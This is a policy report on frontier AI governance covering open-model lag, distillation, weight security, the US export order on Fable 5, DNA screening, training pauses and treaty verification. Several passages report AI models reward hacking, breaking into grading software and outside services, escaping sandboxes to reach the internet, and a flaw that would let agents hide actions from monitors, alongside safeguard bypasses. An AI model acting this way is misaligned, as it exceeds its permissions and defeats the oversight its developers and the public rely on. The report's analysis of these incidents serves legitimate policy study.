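AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these figures. The lag in biology could easily be different, since a developer can leave data on pathogens out of training without making the model worse at programming. AISI also says its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has measured.

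### How long do the safeguards hold?

If the lag persists, a closed model's safeguards hold an ability back for about as long as the lag. Defenders have less time than that, because they first need access to the closed model:

time for repairs = lag − delay before access

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026. If open models trail it by four to seven months, one with similar hacking ability would appear between early August and early November. The first partners would then have four to seven months to find and fix their security flaws. The roughly 150 organisations that got access in early June would have two to five months.

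Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, provides a first check on this estimate. Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights at the end of July, nearly four months after Mythos Preview. AISI and its American counterpart tested the model together, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, including attacks on flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Four months was therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag for this ability, but the test came too early to assess the seven-month estimate.

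Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast a slower spread, with many other developers having models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). Defenders should probably treat four months as a bad case and plan for somewhat longer. They have many repairs to make in that time. The project's first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

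### What a downloader leaves behind

Developers of closed models usually train them to decline harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and watch for suspicious accounts. The classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so people who download a model's weights get only the trained refusals, which AISI says they can often reverse easily. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open models and got past them without difficulty. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any pushback.

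Developers can make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the models have little dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. In 2025, researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, trained small models without material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of further training on the subject, although they could use dangerous text included in a prompt. The method suits biology better than hacking, because writing good software and breaking it require many of the same skills.

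The case for open release is still good. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to a foreign company, and can adapt it to a local language or task. Researchers need model weights for some safety work. Open models are also cheap, although low prices help attackers too. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

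Nobody can take an open model away once it has been released, which is both the main danger of open models and one of their main attractions. A government that builds a public service on one doesn't have to worry that the provider will change the model, raise the price or obey an order to cut off access.

None of the diplomatic forums has agreed on when a developer should keep a model's weights closed. The United States hasn't banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using these models, but it would do little to stop an attacker, who can keep a copy on his own machine.

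### Copying a model through its answers

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so a company that examined accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern. These accusations come from a competitor, but there is other evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry, with official encouragement (*China taps US AI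 models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November).

It is less clear how much distillation adds to extreme risk. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities. Filters on closed models should also block most answers about pathogens or working attacks, so the data a distiller collects will contain few of them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at attacking software. But general skill in reasoning and programming does carry over, and an attacker can use that too.

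American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could be intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions that month, but Zhou notes that by mid-October the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

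In late October, two members of Congress introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would give NIST 180 days to start working with industry on a definition of "distillation attacks" and voluntary standards against them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). For now, companies mostly defend themselves separately. Anthropic changed its service in October to make its models' reasoning harder to extract, but a distiller deterred by this change can try another provider.

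The two governments have mainly argued about property rights. A safety agreement would instead address whether the developer of the copy has tested it for dangerous abilities and given it safeguards of its own. The same issue would arise if an American company distilled an American model with permission.

### How hard is it to steal a model?

Weights are only numbers in files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in:

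(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes more than 18 days, and the security team has a much better chance of noticing it.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a widely used scale that defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

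| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

RAND expected SL5 to take years of work and help from national security agencies. This matters for international agreements because a government that promises to keep a dangerous model restricted can't honour the promise if a foreign intelligence service copies the model.

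Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels in its safety framework, but no international agreement requires developers to meet any of them. The EU code of practice comes fairly close. Companies that sign it must protect their model weights against threats that include insiders and non-state outside attackers, but they choose the measures themselves. In 2024, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly issued non-binding advice that covers protecting weights.

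The United States almost imposed a security standard on other countries. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and set security conditions for foreign data centres that held them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal it.

Restricting access to a model also makes it more attractive to steal. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the security of a restricted-access programme depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. According to Just Security, at least one group has already got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. The group did not obtain the model's weights,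 so Anthropic could still shut it out. If somebody did steal the weights, other governments might not learn of it until the thief used them, since even California requires a theft to be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

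Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

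The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order denied foreign users a capability that a Chinese company's model still had.

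On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement for "deemed exports", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at the end of June.

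The order shows that a government can withdraw paid access across the world in an evening. It also made no distinction among foreigners, so it covered British staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, as well as North Korean hackers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with published rules. Foreign customers would also want such a process, and a right to some warning.

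Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that countries may turn to Chinese models instead. Neither reaction shows that anyone has switched. If many did, the United States would have pushed them from models with strong safeguards to open models with very weak ones, in exchange for a delay that might have lasted only a few months.

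### Which countries' defenders are left out?

Restricted release gives the first defenders a head start on repairs, but only some countries have such defenders.

In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that those with access to Mythos Preview were mainly American technology companies, banks and government agencies. AISI also had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU. The second group of Glasswing partners came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of countries from the Financial Times, which relied on one unnamed source. The list names Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven EU countries. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

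Europe's position has improved since then. In September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, a Ukrainian ministry and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of the company's own cyber tools.

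Excluded countries still get some of the benefit. Polish researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer's fixes protect anyone who installs them, in any country. Fixes to common operating systems and browsers do the same. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine a payment system custom-built for one African central bank, or an old program that a Bolivian water company still depends on.

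A repair can put people who install it late at greater risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. In May 2017, a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, two months after Microsoft had published the repair. Poorer countries often have fewer people to install updates quickly. The International Monetary Fund has found that their financial sectors often have inadequate cybersecurity rules, and FinDev Gateway (2026) expects models like Mythos to put these countries further behind.

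Each new partner with access gives thieves another way in, so instead of handing accounts to hundreds of agencies, a region could share one well-protected team that checks its members' software. ENISA and CERT-EU have already reviewed 27 software projects with frontier models, and software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. An African or Latin American body could do the same if a developer agreed to supply the model and the US government did not forbid it. Chatham House advises such countries to negotiate as a bloc, since AI companies want their trust and their business.

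### A later barrier for biology

A few months' delay helps less in biology than in computing, because a software company can send out a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best and many people then have to receive it. But a language model can supply only information. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence also needs the DNA, which people usually order from a company.

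The company can screen the order by comparing the requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and whether he has a legitimate reason for the order, and they can refuse to supply him. This works whether the customer used a closed, open, distilled or stolen model, or no model.

Screening is mandatory in very few places. At the end of 2025, the United States, Britain and the EU all lacked a law requiring every seller to screen. An American framework from 2024 told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but private buyers could still use companies that didn't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and officials missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech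 Act, which the European Parliament and the member states then had to approve.

Many large DNA sellers screen orders voluntarily, through an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. A refused customer needs only one careless seller, who may be in another country, since DNA is easy to mail.

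Even sellers who screen orders make mistakes. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI can also make screening harder. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that protein-design tools could alter known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software was patched, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

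An agreement on DNA screening would have to bind far fewer parties than an agreement on open models, because few companies make DNA to order, while anybody can download a model. That advantage may shrink because some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. A rule that covered only mail-order companies would miss these machines unless their manufacturers had to build in the same checks.

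## Could a limit on AI training be agreed and checked?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread, so the surest way to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation is not to train a model that has it. No country forbids training such a model. Current laws place extra duties on developers who train models above certain compute thresholds, but they don't limit how large those models can be.

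### Trouble before release

Loss of control may begin well before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. During reinforcement learning, models often have tools that run code, and they can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the software that graded them. A developer may also run hundreds of copies of a model at once, on computers close to the developer's code and the weights of its other models.

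Developers have watched this stage less closely than one might expect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and internal task in which models used tools.

Most legal duties start when a model is released. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and three months is a long interval when the Hugging Face attack lasted three days.

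### AI that does AI research

Developers use their unreleased models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up the work, a company has less time to examine each generation before starting on the next. A model with a hidden flaw could also pass the flaw to its successor, for instance by writing the successor's training code or grading its answers. Outsiders might be slow to notice any of this, since the strongest models inside a company could be well ahead of anything on sale.

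Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation, a process he calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings.

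Other evidence suggests a slower change. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published the same month as the essay, found no sustained twofold acceleration. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

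These findings fit together better than they seem to. Suppose AI did 26% of the work in no time at all, while people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

AI would have to take on half of the work to double the speed. This simple model ignores the help that AI gives with work that people lead, and it assumes that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time. Still, it shows how AI can lead a lot of research without doubling the pace of research. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but another rise like the one between February and August would bring the share to about half by February 2027.

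### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what to restart. It also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

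OpenAI used the time to improve its isolation and monitoring. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. If a serious alarm goes off, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors, which a competitor could save by skipping it.

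The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed the paused work on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

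Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group. The two groups found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier.

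Anthropic paused less. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August).

Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The pauses show that a leading developer will give up some weeks of training after an incident. They are weak evidence that one would pause for much longer, or for a danger that had not yet appeared. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

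### Two calls to slow down

In a July open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", senior employees of several leading laboratories asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* reports that they acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

In his September essay, Amodei asks for more than the letter does, but not for a pause. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so he believes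 an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and it would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed the September essay, but they may not have agreed on what should slow down. Elon Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model helps against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented either of OpenAI's pauses, because both followed internal runs.

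Amodei also wants the slowdown to preserve democracies' lead over China, to give them time for safety work. He supports limits on chip sales and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If China joined, it would help its competitors slow down safely while they tried to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

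### May competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its motive. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

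A promise by four laboratories to develop capabilities more slowly looks a lot like an output restriction. Joint spending on safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, is much easier to defend. Some proposals fall in between. For example, companies might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass alignment tests before they develop it further.

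Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust cases than one might expect. In 1978, a society of American engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public.

European competition law is no more lenient. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) compares a safety agreement between AI companies with the car-emissions cartel. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety agreement would have the opposite purpose, but the case shows that an agreement to limit technical development can be a cartel even if it doesn't fix prices.

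On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to a slowdown that would leave customers with worse products for the same money. The subscribers accept that any one company is free to slow down on its own. Their case relies heavily on Amodei's essay and his rivals' approving replies, but public support for a proposal falls short of a binding agreement. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details.

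American officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical data on cyber threats. That statement would help companies share warnings about a rogue agent, but it doesn't cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

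A national law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of this, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. It would still bind only the companies within that country's reach.

### A treaty with numbers

Some people want to go much further than Amodei. In November, VOA reported that US Representative Yassamin Ansari had called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about loss of control, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence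 until developers can do so safely, which may take decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its executive council. Its main limits apply to training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and better methods produce more capable models with the same compute every year. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

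Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that advances general AI or undermines the monitoring. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways.

A halt by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. A halt by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want nearly every country to join. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits in stages.

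### How could anyone check?

Governments would not trust each other's word on this, so each would want several independent ways of catching a violation.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Who has how much computing power | Smuggled chips and what any chip is doing | Sales and stocks | Partly: no shared register |
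| Detecting large sites | Data centres that draw tens of megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Little beyond what satellites already show | Yes, for large sites |
| Checking workloads | The type and size of a training run | Runs on undeclared chips | Possibly weights, data and methods | No |
| Inspections | Hidden chips and false records at a known site | Unknown sites | A great deal, unless rules limit access | No: no inspectorate exists |
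| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the person knows | Partly: in a few jurisdictions |

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few companies make them. This would cover only new chips, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to search for the old ones. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message from a server can also help to show where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location to a region, but probably can't show which side of a nearby border the chip is on. Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025.

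Satellites work well for detecting the largest training runs. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes a 45-megawatt site, whose cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. Epoch AI already tracks the biggest data centres from satellite images and public records. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only about 320 H100s and less than half a megawatt, which a large office building can supply. At MIRI's threshold, satellites would be nearly useless, and verification would depend almost entirely on the chip count.

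Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training, and the developer later hands over a record of the whole run. Inspectors pick stretches of it at random, repeat the training from one snapshot and see whether they arrive at the next. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, 60 random checks will catch it with a probability of:

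1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a training run were divided into 10,000 stretches, the inspectors would have to repeat only 0.6% of the training, but they would need the weights and the training data. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering customers' requests. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant chips that could report their own use without exposing the model. Scher and colleagues consider this technology immature and expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

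Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Governments find this right too provocative to use, so it deters very little. For a limit on AI training, routine inspections would probably deter more violations than short-notice ones. The METR and Redwood review gives some reason for optimism, since a small team with good access found important monitoring flaws. But OpenAI had invited that team, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors such access.

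Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments can't detect, such as a plan to train a model in secret. California protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. A treaty would also have to protect people who report their own government's project to a foreign inspectorate. They would now risk prosecution for revealing state secrets in both the United States and China.

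### What could defeat a limit?

Someone could evade the limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. Twenty sites with 16 chips each would hold the 320 chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and the chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. Even if the treaty banned linking such sites, inspectors would have to detect the links. The technique has worked on a smaller scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using groups of eight H100s on three continents. That run took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, which is within the range that MIRI proposes to monitor.

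This objection is strongest for smaller training runs. Someone who hid 320 chips could train a model with somewhat less compute than DeepSeek-R1 used, while a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a hundred times as many chips and people who know how to connect them. So a limit might often be evaded at 10²⁴ FLOP but still work fairly well at the frontier.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, it has to shrink a hundredfold, which takes:

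log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, developers could train a model with a banned ability using less compute than the level at which anyone monitors training, which 16 H100s could reach in about 18 days. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as compute. Its proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research. That plan would be undermined if AI did the research itself, because nobody can interview every copy of an agent. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems exist, governments would also have to control how people run models, which is much more invasive. They wrote with mid-2025 politics in mind, and Anthropic's 26% suggests that their simpler version will not be workable for much longer.

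Critics also suspect that limits would protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The French developer Mistral has likewise accused some incumbents of pushing for rules that favour them over competitors. This concern is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it is a weaker objection to a cap on the size of training runs, which would first restrict the companies rich enough to reach it. Licences and expensive paperwork are much more likely to keep newcomers out.

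A limit on training would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a delay of a year or two, and far more would die because of a halt of several decades. MIRI replies that people would keep today's models and many specialised ones, and that no plausible benefit justifies even a 10% chance of extinction. The disagreement is mainly about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would think the treaty gives up far too much, and no experiment can settle which figure is right. Governments would need to believe much less to accept an agreement on slower progress with a date for review.

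### Would Beijing and Washington accept it?

Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also sees no incentive for the United States to bind its industry by treaty when Washington can regulate at home. On this view, governments may cooperate seriously only after a crisis.

There is some Chinese interest in verification. Zeng and colleagues, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommend coordinating verification so that others can check and compare safety commitments over time. However, they do not speak for the Chinese government. Checks on a commitment to test a model are also much easier to accept than letting foreigners watch its training.

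Governments have changed their minds about inspectors before. The Soviet Union long dismissed on-site inspection as a cover for spying. Then, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, whereas Shavit's method, the best check on a training run, exposes the weights. China would therefore find the chip count and the satellites much easier to accept than this method.

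Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. He opposes global regulation, so he might at most accept a limit that he and Xi set themselves, as part of their joint guardrails, and that barely affects the American lead.

As a modest first step, the two governments could each declare their data centres above, say, 50 megawatts and roughly how many AI chips each centre holds. Each government could check the other's list against satellite images and sales records without seeing any weights or code, and neither would have to answer to an international regulator. The declarations would not limit anything by themselves, but without such a count neither government could tell whether the other was keeping to a limit.

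## Why do the gaps persist, and who could close them?

Some missing arrangements are much harder to agree on than others, depending largely on what a country would gain by not cooperating. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two problems that people debating AI governance often treat as one.

### Warning and limiting

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to warn the other when an AI agent escapes from a company on its own territory. In both tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

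| Warning of an accident | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B warns, A does better by warning too (4 instead of 3), because the exchange continues and both can contain accidents early. If B stays silent, A prefers silence (2 instead of 1), since it would otherwise embarrass itself and get nothing back. Two countries can therefore remain stuck in silence although both would prefer to exchange warnings. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A doesn't need to be certain of B. If p is the chance that B will warn, A gains by warning when:

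4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 0.5

A working channel and a few alerts that proved true might raise A's confidence past that point, without inspectors or penalties.

Limiting AI training has a different structure.

| Limiting training | B keeps the limit | B trains anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A trains anyway | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by training, and the same is true of B. Both therefore train and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a limit that held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because A would gain by cheating even if it were sure that B would comply. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the penalty costs F points, cheating stops paying when:

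q × F > 1

The penalty has to exceed 2 points if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 points if the chance is 10%, which is far more than anything else at stake in the table. Weak verification therefore requires penalties so severe that governments are unlikely to accept them.

Experts also seem to find warnings easier to agree on. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed specialists for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They concluded that incident reporting, a shared vocabulary of risks and help with building expertise were the most feasible forms of cooperation in the near future, because none requires anyone to hand over sensitive technical details.

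### Where the tables mislead

Real agreements have more than two parties. If two developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a limit, and their choices are independent, the chance that both do is about 90%. With twelve developers it is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Warnings are less fragile, because one country's alert is useful even if ten others stay silent.

Companies also have their own interests. A government may want to exchange warnings while the company whose agent escaped would rather say nothing. Antitrust law might also stop companies from agreeing on a limit they want. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the signatories of the White House accord "will meet regularly" to set safety standards, and suggests that this could work as the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for. That seems optimistic, since a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law and customers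 could still sue.

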